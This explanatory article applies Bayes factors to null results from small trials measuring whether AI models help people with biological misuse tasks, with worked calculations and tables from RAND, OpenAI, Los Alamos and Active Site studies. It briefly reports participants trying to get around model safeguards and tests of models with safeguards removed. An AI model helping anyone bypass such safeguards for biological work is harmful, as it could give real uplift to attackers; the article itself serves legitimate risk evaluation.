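# Bayes factors for null results in small AI misuse uplift trials

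## What a null result is and what a Bayes factor measures

An uplift trial measures how much access to an AI model improves people's performance on tasks relevant to misuse, such as the laboratory steps for making a virus. "Uplift" means the improvement over what similar people achieve with the internet alone. Several of these trials were small and found no statistically significant difference. For example, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5.2% of novices with large language models (LLMs) completed a core laboratory workflow, against 6.6% of novices without them.

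The phrase "no significant difference" can describe strong evidence against uplift or almost no evidence at all, so a reader who feared substantial uplift can't judge from it how far to change their mind. A Bayes factor distinguishes the two cases by dividing the probability of the data under one hypothesis by their probability under another. No researcher seems to have published Bayes factors for the uplift trials, but anyone can calculate them from the reported numbers.

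### The two-arm trial and its p-value

In the basic design, researchers randomly assign participants to two groups, or arms, so that apart from chance the groups differ only in the tools they have. The LLM arm gets one or more language models plus the internet, and the internet arm gets only the internet. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, describes this as a common comparison in safety testing.

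In a hypothetical trial with 10 people per arm, each person either passes or fails a task. Three people pass in the internet arm and four in the LLM arm. The effect estimate is the size of the effect observed in the data, which here is 40% minus 30%, or 10 percentage points.

The true uplift could be quite different. With so few people, a lot depends on who happened to land in which arm. The standard error is the typical distance between a trial's estimate and the true effect that arises from chance alone. For a difference between two pass rates, the usual approximation multiplies each arm's pass rate by its fail rate, divides by the number of people in the arm, adds the two results and takes the square root:

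standard error = √(0.3 × 0.7 / 10 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 10) ≈ 0.21

That is 21 percentage points, twice the size of the estimate itself. Four times as many participants would halve it.

The p-value turns this comparison into a probability. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), from the American Statistical Association, defines it informally as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a data summary at least as extreme as the one observed. That model normally includes the null hypothesis, here that the AI makes no difference. In the invented trial, seven people passed across the two arms. If the AI made no difference, those seven were as likely to fall mostly in one arm as mostly in the other, so the probability of four or more passes in the LLM arm was exactly one half. The one-sided p-value, which counts only results in the direction of uplift, is therefore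 0.5.

By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is 0.05 or lower. That number does not follow from probability theory. Jeffreys (1935), in *Some Tests of Significance, Treated by the Theory of Probability*, complained that the usual cut-off was a "rather arbitrary multiple of the standard error". Wasserstein and Lazar repeat the statistician George Cobb's explanation of why 0.05 is still used: colleges teach it because scientists and journal editors use it, and scientists use it because their colleges taught it.

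A null result is one that is not statistically significant. It doesn't necessarily mean that the researchers saw no difference. In the invented trial, the LLM arm did better, but the difference was far from significant.

A high p-value also does not make the null hypothesis probable. Its calculation assumes that the null is true, so it cannot also measure how believable the null is. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, point out that a large p-value shows only that the data are not unusual under the null, and that the same data may fit many other hypotheses as well or better. A 95% confidence interval is the range of effect sizes that a test at the 0.05 level would not reject. For the invented trial it runs from roughly −32 to +52 percentage points, which includes both zero uplift and a doubling of the pass rate from 30%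 to 60%. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, puts the share of scientific papers that mistake "not significant" for "no effect" at around half.

Greenland and colleagues add that a p-value depends on every assumption behind the analysis, including the assumption that participants kept to the protocol. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that search engines now have AI built in, and that people in the internet arm of an uplift trial may use commercial AI tools after hours. Either would make the two arms more alike and a null result more likely. A Bayes factor calculated from the same data has the same problem.

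### Likelihoods and their ratio

A p-value involves only one hypothesis, the null. Bartoš, Pawel and Wagenmakers (2022), in *When Evidence and Significance Collide*, argue that measuring evidence for or against the null requires specifying an alternative. A result that is surprising under the null may be just as surprising under the alternative, in which case it favors neither.

The comparison uses the likelihood of each hypothesis, which is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true. This differs from everyday English, where "the likelihood of uplift" would mean the probability that uplift exists.

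Suppose that the worried person had something specific in mind: access to an LLM would double the pass rate from 30% to 60%. Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic short, that everyone knows the baseline rate, the share of the internet arm that succeeds, to be 30%. The internet arm's results then have the same probability under both hypotheses and cancel out. What remains is the four passes in the LLM arm. There are 210 ways to pick four people out of 10, so the two likelihoods are:

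- No uplift (true pass rate 30%): 210 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7⁶ = 0.200
- Uplift (true pass rate 60%): 210 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4⁶ = 0.111

Dividing the top number by the bottom one gives 1.8. The data were 1.8 times as probable if the LLM did nothing as they were if it doubled the pass rate. This ratio is the Bayes factor for the null, or BF01:

BF01 = P(data | null) / P(data | uplift)

The vertical bar means "given", and the subscript puts the null (0) before the alternative (1). Many authors report the inverse, BF10, where large values support the effect, so it helps to check which of the two a paper reports.

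### Averaging over effect sizes

Few people who worry about uplift would commit themselves to exactly 60%. The choice matters a great deal, as the same four passes show when the alternative changes:

| True pass rate in the LLM arm | Probability of 4 passes in 10 | BF01 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (the null) | 0.200 | |
| 40% | 0.251 | 0.8 |
| 60% | 0.111 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 0.006 | 36 |
| 40%, 60% or 80%, equally probable | 0.123 | 1.6 |

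Given these data, a pass rate of 80% is almost certainly wrong, but a rate of 40% fits them slightly better than the null does, so someone who expected 40% has no reason to lower that estimate.

The last row shows how to handle a hypothesis that allows for more than one effect size. Before seeing the data, the analyst gives each possible size of uplift a probability. These probabilities form the prior over effect sizes, in this case one third each for 40%, 60% and 80%. The analyst then calculates the likelihood at each size and takes the average, weighted by the prior:

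P(data | uplift) = ⅓ × 0.251 + ⅓ × 0.111 + ⅓ × 0.006 = 0.123

This average is the marginal likelihood. When the prior covers a continuous range, an integral replaces the sum. *Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995), the standard review of the subject, also describes the marginal likelihood as a predictive probability, meaning how probable the observed data were under the hypothesis before anyone collected them.

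The analyst has to average over the effect sizes because, if they could pick the one closest to the observed result, the uplift hypothesis would never do worse than the null. With averaging, a hypothesis that allows for very large effects is less well supported when the data show a small one, because part of its prior is on sizes that fit the data badly.

Harold Jeffreys, the Cambridge scientist who developed the method in the 1930s, worked through a continuous example that fits the invented trial. Applied to the trial, it treats every true pass rate from 0% to 100% as equally probable for the LLM arm. This is broader than an uplift hypothesis because it also allows for an LLM that makes people worse. Each possible count of passes, from 0 to 10, then has a probability of 1/11, and BF01 is 0.200 × 11 = 2.2. If the LLM arm had matched the baseline exactly, with three passes, BF01 would have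 been only 2.9, and no other count gives a higher value. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) notes that Jeffreys himself remarked that a small sample cannot give a decisive answer either way with this formula.

### Prior odds and posterior odds

The Bayes factor gives the size of the change of mind. Where a person ends up depends also on where they began:

posterior odds = prior odds × BF01

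The odds for the null are its probability divided by the probability of uplift. Someone who thinks uplift is three times as probable as no uplift has prior odds of 1/3 for the null. Multiplying these by the BF01 of 1.8 from the invented trial gives posterior odds of 0.6, so the probability of uplift falls from 75% to about 63%. A person who began at 50% would move to 36%, and one who began at 90% would move to 83%. These figures assume that the pass rate is either 30% or 60%. The null result should therefore shift opinion a little, but the people who began at 75% and 90% would still consider uplift more likely than no uplift.

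Kass and Raftery stress that the multiplier is the same whatever the prior odds. Researchers can therefore report a single BF01 for readers who disagree about whether there is any uplift, and each reader can supply their own odds. The Bayes factor does depend on the prior over effect sizes, which describes how large the uplift would be if it existed, so readers who disagree about that size need separate Bayes factors. Jeffreys gave half of the total probability to the null value and spread the other half over the remaining possibilities. This makes the prior odds 1, so the posterior odds equal the Bayes factor.

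### Absence of evidence and evidence of absence

Dienes (2014), in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results*, observes that a non-significant result can mean either that there is evidence for the null or that the data are too insensitive to tell the hypotheses apart, and that researchers have often picked one interpretation without a good reason. BF01 distinguishes the two. A value well above 1 means the data support "no uplift" over the stated alternative. A value close to 1 means the data barely favor either hypothesis, so the trial should leave opinions roughly where they were. A value well below 1 is evidence for uplift, even if the p-value is above 0.05.

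A large project that repeated published cancer biology experiments counted a null result as successfully replicated if neither the original study nor the repeat was significant. By that rule, 11 of 15 null results were replicated. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of "null results"*, calculated Bayes factors for the same experiments and found that only one of the 15 had a BF01 above 3 in both studies. Among the pairs that met the significance rule, one with fairly small effects and larger samples gave values of 5 and 4.1 in favour of no effect. Another, with very few subjects, gave about 0.9 and 0.6, which is close to no evidence and slightly favours an effect.

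Null results can be informative. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* covers 43 null results from the 2015 volume of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The evidence for no effect was strong on average, but it varied widely between trials and was generally stronger in larger samples. A null result from a small uplift trial may therefore be weaker evidence of no effect.

Bartoš and colleagues describe two clinical trials in which the p-value and the Bayes factor support different conclusions. In a trial of early invasive treatment for cardiac arrest, the odds of a good outcome were 1.63 times as high with the treatment, but the p-value was 0.09 and the investigators reported no significant improvement. But the Bayes factor favoured a benefit for a wide range of plausible alternatives, with a BF01 as low as 0.23. In a trial of screening for atrial fibrillation, a heart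 rhythm disorder, the observed reduction in risk was only 4%, but the p-value was 0.045 and the investigators concluded that screening helped. The data were more than 1,000 times as probable under no effect as under the 30% reduction the investigators had assumed when planning the trial.

### Verbal scales

Statisticians have attached words to ranges of the Bayes factor. The two best-known scales grade evidence against a null hypothesis. Jeffreys put every value on the other side into a single grade, "null hypothesis supported". But the ratio works the same way in both directions, and Kass and Raftery say that it can equally well provide evidence for a null. Turned round, the scales look like this:

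| BF01, Jeffreys | Evidence for the null | BF01, Kass and Raftery | Evidence for the null |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3.2 | Bare mention | 1 to 3 | Bare mention |
| 3.2 to 10 | Substantial | 3 to 20 | Positive |
| 10 to 32 | Strong | 20 to 150 | Strong |
| 32 to 100 | Very strong | Above 150 | Very strong |
| Above 100 | Decisive | | |

The invented trial's 1.8 is worth no more than a bare mention on either scale. A BF01 of 12 would be "strong" evidence on Jeffreys's scale but only "positive" on Kass and Raftery's, because the cut-offs are conventions, like the 0.05 threshold for p-values. Kass and Raftery call their categories "a rough descriptive statement" about standards of evidence in science, and they cite an argument that a criminal conviction on forensic evidence alone would need odds of at least 1,000. Dienes offers some justification for the cut-off of 3. When the observed effect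 is about as large as the theory predicted, a Bayes factor of 3 for the effect corresponds roughly to a p-value of 0.05, so the cut-off requires about as much evidence as scientists usually require.

### The point null

All of these calculations compare uplift with a point null, the hypothesis that the true uplift is exactly zero. A point null is convenient because it contains a single effect size and needs no averaging. It is also stricter than most people concerned about misuse would want, since it excludes an uplift of half a percentage point, which might not matter. In one case among the cancer studies, with sample sizes of 514 and 1,153, Pawel and colleagues found that the data were incompatible with an effect of exactly zero but compatible with effects too small to be of practical interest. The first calculations for the uplift trials keep the point null for simplicity. Later ones replace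 it with the hypothesis of "no meaningful uplift", which means no uplift above a threshold chosen in advance as large enough to matter for risk.

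## The uplift trials and the numbers they reported

Calculating a Bayes factor from a published uplift trial requires the difference between the arms' average scores and its standard error, or the number of passes in each arm if participants simply passed or failed. Four trials without a significant main result reported such figures. RAND and OpenAI scored written work, while Los Alamos National Laboratory and the research organisation Active Site tested novices in a real laboratory.

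The models in these trials date from summer 2023 to August 2025. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the results are evidence about the models tested, not today's. The two oldest trials are no longer relevant to current risk, but their numbers still illustrate the method.

### Written plans and answers

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise run by RAND, a US research institute. Teams of three people played malicious groups and planned a biological attack on paper. RAND gave each of four fictional scenarios to three teams. One team had only the internet, one had the internet and a model labelled LLM A, and one had the internet and a model labelled LLM B. There were therefore 12 main teams, four per condition. The researchers did not name the models, which were available in summer 2023. Teams had seven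 weeks, with at most 80 hours of work per member.

Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, rated the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The final "viability" score is the square root of the biological rating times the operational rating. This penalises lopsided plans: ratings of 3 and 3 give a score of 3.0, but 5 and 1 give only 2.2. The 12 scores were:

| Scenario | Internet only | LLM A | LLM B |
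|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet teams on average (p = 0.87), and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25). Taken together, the LLM teams scored 0.22 points lower than the internet teams (p = 0.64).

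Mouton and colleagues did not print standard errors, but anyone can work them out from the scores. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores in a group spread around their average, is 0.58 for the internet teams and 1.25 for the LLM A teams. With four teams in each group:

standard error = √(0.58² / 4 + 1.25² / 4) ≈ 0.69

Dividing the estimate of 0.12 by the standard error of 0.69 gives 0.17, which matches the t-value in the RAND report. Calculating the standard error the same way gives 0.44 for LLM B and 0.46 for the two models combined.

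With so few teams, one unusual team can shift the result. The internet team in scenario 4 spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise and got the lowest score in its arm. Without that team, the internet average would be 3.70, a rise of 0.18 points, nearly as large as the combined effect of the two models.

RAND also ran three extra teams on scenario 3, all with an LLM, and left them out of the main comparison. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or LLMs, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third team was skilled at getting around a model's safeguards and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. However, only four experts rated its plan, and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues attributed this team's score mainly to careful reading of the academic literature,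 and concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had an LLM.

Mouton and colleagues mainly concluded that planning such an attack was beyond what the models could assist with. The scores alone are too noisy to support that, and they acknowledge that the small sample may explain the lack of significance. They also relied on the chat logs, where they found no critical information that gave the LLM teams a meaningful advantage. But LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the internet. The trial therefore measured the help available from models with their safeguards on, which may be less than the models could have given without them.

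OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 student-level participants. In each group, 25 people were randomly assigned to use the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and the internet, and the other 25 to use the internet alone. The experts with GPT-4 used a research-only variant that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while the students used the standard version and spent some time trying to get around its safeguards.

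Participants worked alone, in sessions of up to five hours, on five written tasks about different stages of creating a biological threat. Graders scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which arm it came from. Average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among experts and 0.25 points higher among students. The differences in completeness were 0.82 and 0.41 points. OpenAI warns that the gain in completeness may partly reflect the length of model-written text, since people who search the internet don't always write down every detail they find. It found no clear effect on innovation, on the time people took or on how difficult they found the tasks.

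None of the differences was significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests it had run, though it acknowledges in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only one tested.

OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, a level it considered more concerning. On one task, 1 of the 25 experts with only the internet reached that score, compared with 4 of the 25 with GPT-4. This is one of ten such comparisons (five tasks in two groups), so it is better used as a worked example than as the trial's result. The count was higher with GPT-4 on almost every task, but again no difference was significant.

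OpenAI summed up its findings as "at most a mild uplift" and thought the unrestricted GPT-4 might help experts find dangerous information. RAND had concluded from its own non-significant result that the models did not help. OpenAI suggested explanations for the disagreement, including its unrestricted model and larger sample.

### Work in the laboratory

A good written answer is still far from a working experiment, and two trials tested whether models help novices with laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos, a US government laboratory, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory before. They attempted a common three-day procedure that makes bacteria produce a particular protein. Five could use only the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT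 o1, an OpenAI reasoning model.

On the first attempt, one person in the internet arm and three in the LLM arm completed all three days. Everyone who failed could try again, and after two attempts the totals were three and four. A chemical test then confirmed the protein in samples from two people in the internet arm and three in the LLM arm. The gap between the same ten people is therefore 40 percentage points by the first count and 20 by either of the others. Experts helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised the pass rates in both arms, especially on the second attempt.

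The researchers published no p-values. Fisher's exact test, which gave 0.5 for the invented trial, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.26 for the first attempt and 0.50 for two attempts. Romero-Severson and colleagues describe the results as consistent with uplift but say that measuring its size would take a larger study. The results are also consistent with no uplift. The researchers argue that uplift studies should focus on describing how people use AI, because participants and settings vary too much for formal hypothesis tests.

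Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) mentions a still smaller laboratory pilot from 2024. Eight people carried out basic procedures, some with a version of Claude and the rest with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, which left the model little room to improve performance. Anthropic did not consider this strong evidence either way. Its account gives no pass counts, so a Bayes factor cannot be calculated from it.

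Active Site's trial was much larger. Between June and August 2025, Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used safe materials and did not form one continuous procedure. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no protocols, and had to identify the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

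The 77 people in the LLM arm could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, all without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges. The models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 from the start, and GPT-5 from August. For the 76 people in the internet arm, the researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. Four people in that arm later reported using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change any conclusion.

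The researchers registered their main outcome in advance: completing all three of the core tasks, which were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Staff who assessed the samples did not know who had produced them. The results for everyone assigned to an arm were:

| Outcome | Internet arm (76) | LLM arm (77) | Risk ratio | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full core workflow | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
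| Pipetting | 59 (77.6%) | 63 (81.8%) | 1.05 | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 14 (18.4%) | 12 (15.6%) | 0.85 | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 9 (11.8%) | 14 (18.2%) | 1.54 | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | 5 (6.6%) | 8 (10.4%) | 1.58 | 0.290 |

The risk ratio is the success rate in the LLM arm divided by the rate in the internet arm, so a value above 1 means the LLM arm succeeded more often. The counts for individual tasks follow from the published rates, differences and ratios.

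Only nine people completed the core workflow, so its risk ratio is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the LLM could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The cell culture result is far more informative because 95 people succeeded. The success rate in that task was 13.6 percentage points higher in the LLM arm, with an interval from −1.8 to 28.1.

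The cell culture result also depends on whom the analysis includes. Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, 40 of 64 succeeded with the internet and 51 of 64 with LLMs, a significant difference (p = 0.025). But attendance happens after random assignment, so the people who kept coming may differ between arms. The researchers also did not correct for testing several tasks. Comparing everyone assigned to each arm is a safer basis for a Bayes factor.

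Hong and colleagues found other signs that the models helped. People in the LLM arm succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the completion rate was higher in the LLM arm for 21 of them. These measures capture partial progress, which a count of finished tasks does not.

Because so few people completed the harder tasks, the researchers also fitted a Bayesian model that pools all five tasks and allows for differences in skill between participants. They decided on this analysis after the trial. For a typical task of this kind, the model gives a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true ratio has a 95% probability of being in that range, given the model and its priors. The model puts the probability of a ratio above 1 at 85.5%. That figure is not a Bayes factor,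 because the model has no separate hypothesis of exactly zero uplift.

Hong and colleagues concluded that LLMs from mid-2025 did not substantially increase the completion of complex laboratory procedures but brought a modest benefit. That conclusion fits the data better than "no effect" would. The main outcome slightly favoured the internet arm, while most other results favoured the LLM arm.

### Trials that found uplift

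Some small trials have found clear uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Forty-seven participants with a technical background worked either with or without LLMs, usually on a single task. The other ten alternated between working with and without LLMs across many questions, so the researchers could compare each person with themselves, which removes much of the noise from differences in ability.

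Zhang and colleagues report that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is a ratio of the odds of a correct answer. The share of correct answers rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. The LLM users did better on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long virology task, where the average score was 0.582 without LLMs and 0.534 with them. The researchers had given participants the key scientific paper for that task, which may have left the models with less to add.

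In 2025, Anthropic found uplift when people used Claude to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan. One group used only the internet, while the model-assisted participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The groups had only 8 to 10 people, according to *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. Anthropic reports that participants with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 states that the company released Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out a dangerous level of capability.

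This trial had a similar task to RAND's and a similarly small number of data points, but a very different outcome. Anthropic attributes the change to better models. That is plausible, but the RAND teams also had to deal with refusals, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. The result does show that a small trial can detect uplift if the effect is large enough relative to the noise.

Anthropic ran two further trials for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biological scenario. *Section 2*, an online summary of the company's evaluations, reports an average of 4.3 critical failures in the virology trial with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. No participant produced a complete protocol. These averages compare two models, so they can't provide a Bayes factor for uplift over the internet.

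By June 2026, Anthropic believed that its next model, Mythos 5, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" if it had no safeguards. This was an overall judgement, not one based on a single trial. Tests with people still influence such decisions. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, finds that Anthropic's case for placing that model below the company's next danger threshold rests mostly on evaluations in which people worked with it.

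### The figures for the calculations

The table below shows the results of the four trials without a significant main result. The p-values for RAND are two-sided, and the others are one-sided. The two p-values marked with an asterisk come from the Fisher's exact tests above, not from the researchers. "SE" is the standard error, and "n.s." means that OpenAI reported the difference as not significant.

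| Trial and models | Outcome | Internet arm | LLM arm | Effect estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, LLM A (2023) | Plan score, 1 to 9 | 3.52 (4 teams) | 3.64 (4 teams) | +0.12 (SE 0.69) | 0.87 |
| Same trial, LLM B (2023) | Plan score, 1 to 9 | 3.52 (4 teams) | 2.96 (4 teams) | −0.56 (SE 0.44) | 0.25 |
| Same trial, both models | Plan score, 1 to 9 | 3.52 (4 teams) | 3.30 (8 teams) | −0.22 (SE 0.46) | 0.64 |
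| OpenAI, GPT-4 (2023) | Experts' accuracy, 1 to 10 | 25 people | 25 people | +0.88 | n.s. |
| Same trial | Students' accuracy, 1 to 10 | 25 people | 25 people | +0.25 | n.s. |
| Same trial | Experts scoring 8 or more on one task | 1 of 25 | 4 of 25 | +12 points | n.s. |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, ChatGPT o1 | Success on first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | +40 points | 0.26* |
| Same trial | Success within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | +20 points | 0.50* |
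| Hong and colleagues, several models (mid-2025) | Full core workflow | 5 of 76 | 4 of 77 | −1.4 points | 0.759 |
| Same trial | Cell culture | 42 of 76 | 53 of 77 | +13.6 points | 0.059 |
| Same trial | Typical task, pooled model | 76 people | 77 people | Risk ratio 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | none |

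## Why a p-value above 0.05 says little in a small trial

News reports on an uplift trial often mention only that the difference between the arms was not significant. That result has its own Bayes factor, which depends on the trial's power. Power is the probability that a trial yields a significant result if the true effect has a stated size. As Pawel and colleagues point out, a trial with 80% power for some effect will miss it one time in five. A trial's power depends on the size of the effect, because large effects are easier to detect than small ones.

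### The evidence in a bare "not significant"

Suppose a reader knows only the verdict. The data then consist of one event, "the result was not significant", and BF01 compares the probability of that event under the two hypotheses. If the AI makes no difference, a test with a significance threshold of α (usually 0.05) comes out significant with probability α, so the event has probability 1 − α. If the uplift has the stated size, the event has probability 1 − power. Therefore:

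BF01 = (1 − α) / (1 − power)

If a trial has 50% power to detect a given uplift, a p-value above 0.05 is 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 times as likely when there is no uplift as when there is uplift of that size. Abadie (2018) uses the same reasoning in *On Statistical Non-Significance* to work out how people's beliefs should change when they learn only whether a result was significant.

The table below applies the formula to a trial that compares two arms' average scores with a one-sided t-test. The standardised effect is the true difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Each cell gives the power followed by BF01.

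| People per arm | Effect of 0.2 | Effect of 0.5 | Effect of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11%, 1.1 | 28%, 1.3 | 53%, 2.0 |
| 25 | 17%, 1.1 | 54%, 2.1 | 87%, 7.5 |
| 75 | 34%, 1.4 | 92%, 12 | 99.9%, over 1,000 |

With 10 people per arm, a p-value above 0.05 is by itself barely evidence even against a large effect. With 25 per arm, the size of each of OpenAI's groups, it is substantial evidence against a large effect but hardly any against a small one. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample was only big enough to detect very large effects.

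Someone who considers several effect sizes possible can average the power over their prior. If effect sizes of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 are equally probable, the average power with 25 people per arm is 53% and BF01 is 2.0.

Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2015), in *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios*, derive the corresponding Bayes factor in favour of an effect when all we know is that the result was significant. It equals power divided by α. In a trial with 25% power, a significant result gives a Bayes factor of 0.25 / 0.05 = 5 in favour of uplift, while a null result gives only 0.95 / 0.75 = 1.3 against it. A null result in a small trial is therefore very little evidence against uplift, even though a significant result would have been some evidence for it.

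In large trials the imbalance reverses, and a null result is stronger evidence than a significant one. Power cannot exceed 100%, so knowing only that a result was significant at the 0.05 level gives a Bayes factor of at most 20 in favour of an effect, whereas the Bayes factor in favour of no effect from a null result keeps growing as power approaches 100%. Abadie argues on similar grounds that null results from large datasets are often more informative than significant ones, and that journals are wrong to neglect them. His argument doesn't make null results from small uplift trials more informative, but it does explain why "null results are uninformative" is a bad general rule.

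### Why Active Site had less power than it planned

Hong and colleagues designed the Active Site trial to have 90% power, which they calculated would take about 75 people per arm if 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the LLM arm completed the core workflow. If those assumptions had held, a result known only to have p above 0.05 would have given a Bayes factor of 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5 in favor of no effect over an effect of that size.

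Only 6.6% of the internet arm succeeded. The odds of success are the share of people who succeed divided by the share who fail, and the odds ratio is the LLM arm's odds divided by the internet arm's. With a baseline success rate of 6.6%, Hong and colleagues put the power at about 36% for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. Knowing only that the result was not significant therefore gives a Bayes factor of about 1.5 in favor of no effect over a doubling of the odds, and about 3.5 over a tripling. The trial was designed to detect an odds ratio of 2.9, so it lost most of its expected evidence even against an effect of about that size.

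The reason is that the same odds ratio produces a smaller gap between the arms when success is rare:

| Scenario | Internet arm | LLM arm | Gap (points) | Standard error (points) | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 | 7.2 | 3.0 |
| Odds ratio of 3, observed baseline | 6.6% | 17.4% | 10.9 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Odds ratio of 2, observed baseline | 6.6% | 12.3% | 5.8 | 4.7 | 1.2 |

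Between the first row and the second, the gap halves but the standard error falls by only about a quarter. In a one-sided test, the observed gap must be at least roughly 1.6 standard errors to be significant, so a true gap of 1.2 standard errors will usually give a non-significant result.

Participants had to succeed at all three tasks to complete the core workflow, so difficulty with any one lowered the final count. The plan assumed that 53% of the internet arm would succeed at cell culture, 58.5% at molecular cloning and 42% at virus production. The actual cell culture rate was close, at 55.3%, but the other two were less than a third of the assumed rates. Hong and colleagues suggest that the procedures were much harder for novices than expert advice and pilot tests had indicated. Subject experts and experienced forecasters were also too optimistic in a companion survey, predicting completion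 rates of 12% and 27% for the two arms. If they had been right, the power would have been about 76%, and a non-significant result alone would have given a Bayes factor of about 4 in favor of no effect.

Because there were so few successes, the researchers also replaced their planned z-test with Fisher's exact test, before they knew who was in which arm. The z-test relies on an approximation that fails when successes are rare. Fisher's test is usually stricter in this situation, which tends to lower the power further.

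Calculating power after a trial is often a mistake. Dienes explains that power based on the observed effect follows directly from the p-value, so it adds no information beyond it. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by taking only the baseline rate from the data and choosing the effect sizes independently.

### What the exact results add

Reporting only that p was above 0.05 leaves out which arm did better and by how much. Bayarri and colleagues note that their formula gives the right Bayesian answer only for someone who doesn't know the p-value. The same is true of the formula for a null result, so anyone with access to the results can get a better answer.

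In the Active Site trial, nine people completed the core workflow, four of them in the LLM arm. Taking the total of nine as given, as Fisher's test does, the probability that exactly four were in the LLM arm is 0.251 if the AI made no difference, 0.105 if it doubled the odds of success and 0.041 if it tripled them. Dividing the first probability by each of the others gives BF01 values of 2.4 and 6.1. Both are higher than one would expect from a p-value above 0.05 alone, because the LLM arm did slightly worse than the internet arm.

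The same calculation gives a very different answer for cell culture, where 53 of 77 people succeeded with LLMs and 42 of 76 succeeded without them. For that task, the bare-verdict values use the usual normal approximation, which gives a power of about 66% for an odds ratio of 2 and 94% for an odds ratio of 3.

| Outcome | p-value | Odds ratio under uplift | BF01, bare verdict | BF01, exact counts |
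|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core workflow | 0.759 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Core workflow | 0.759 | 3 | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| Cell culture | 0.059 | 2 | 2.8 | 0.24 |
| Cell culture | 0.059 | 3 | about 15 | 0.7 |

Both outcomes are null results, but they point in opposite directions. The cell culture counts are about four times as probable if the LLMs doubled the odds of success as they are if the LLMs did nothing, yet someone told only that the difference was not significant would count it as evidence against uplift. The factor of four is close to the best case for uplift because the observed odds ratio was 1.8, near the assumed doubling. A prior that also covers much larger or smaller effects would give a smaller factor. Even so, 53 successes against 42 cannot reasonably be read as evidence that the LLMs were useless.

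### Why a larger p-value is not stronger evidence for the null

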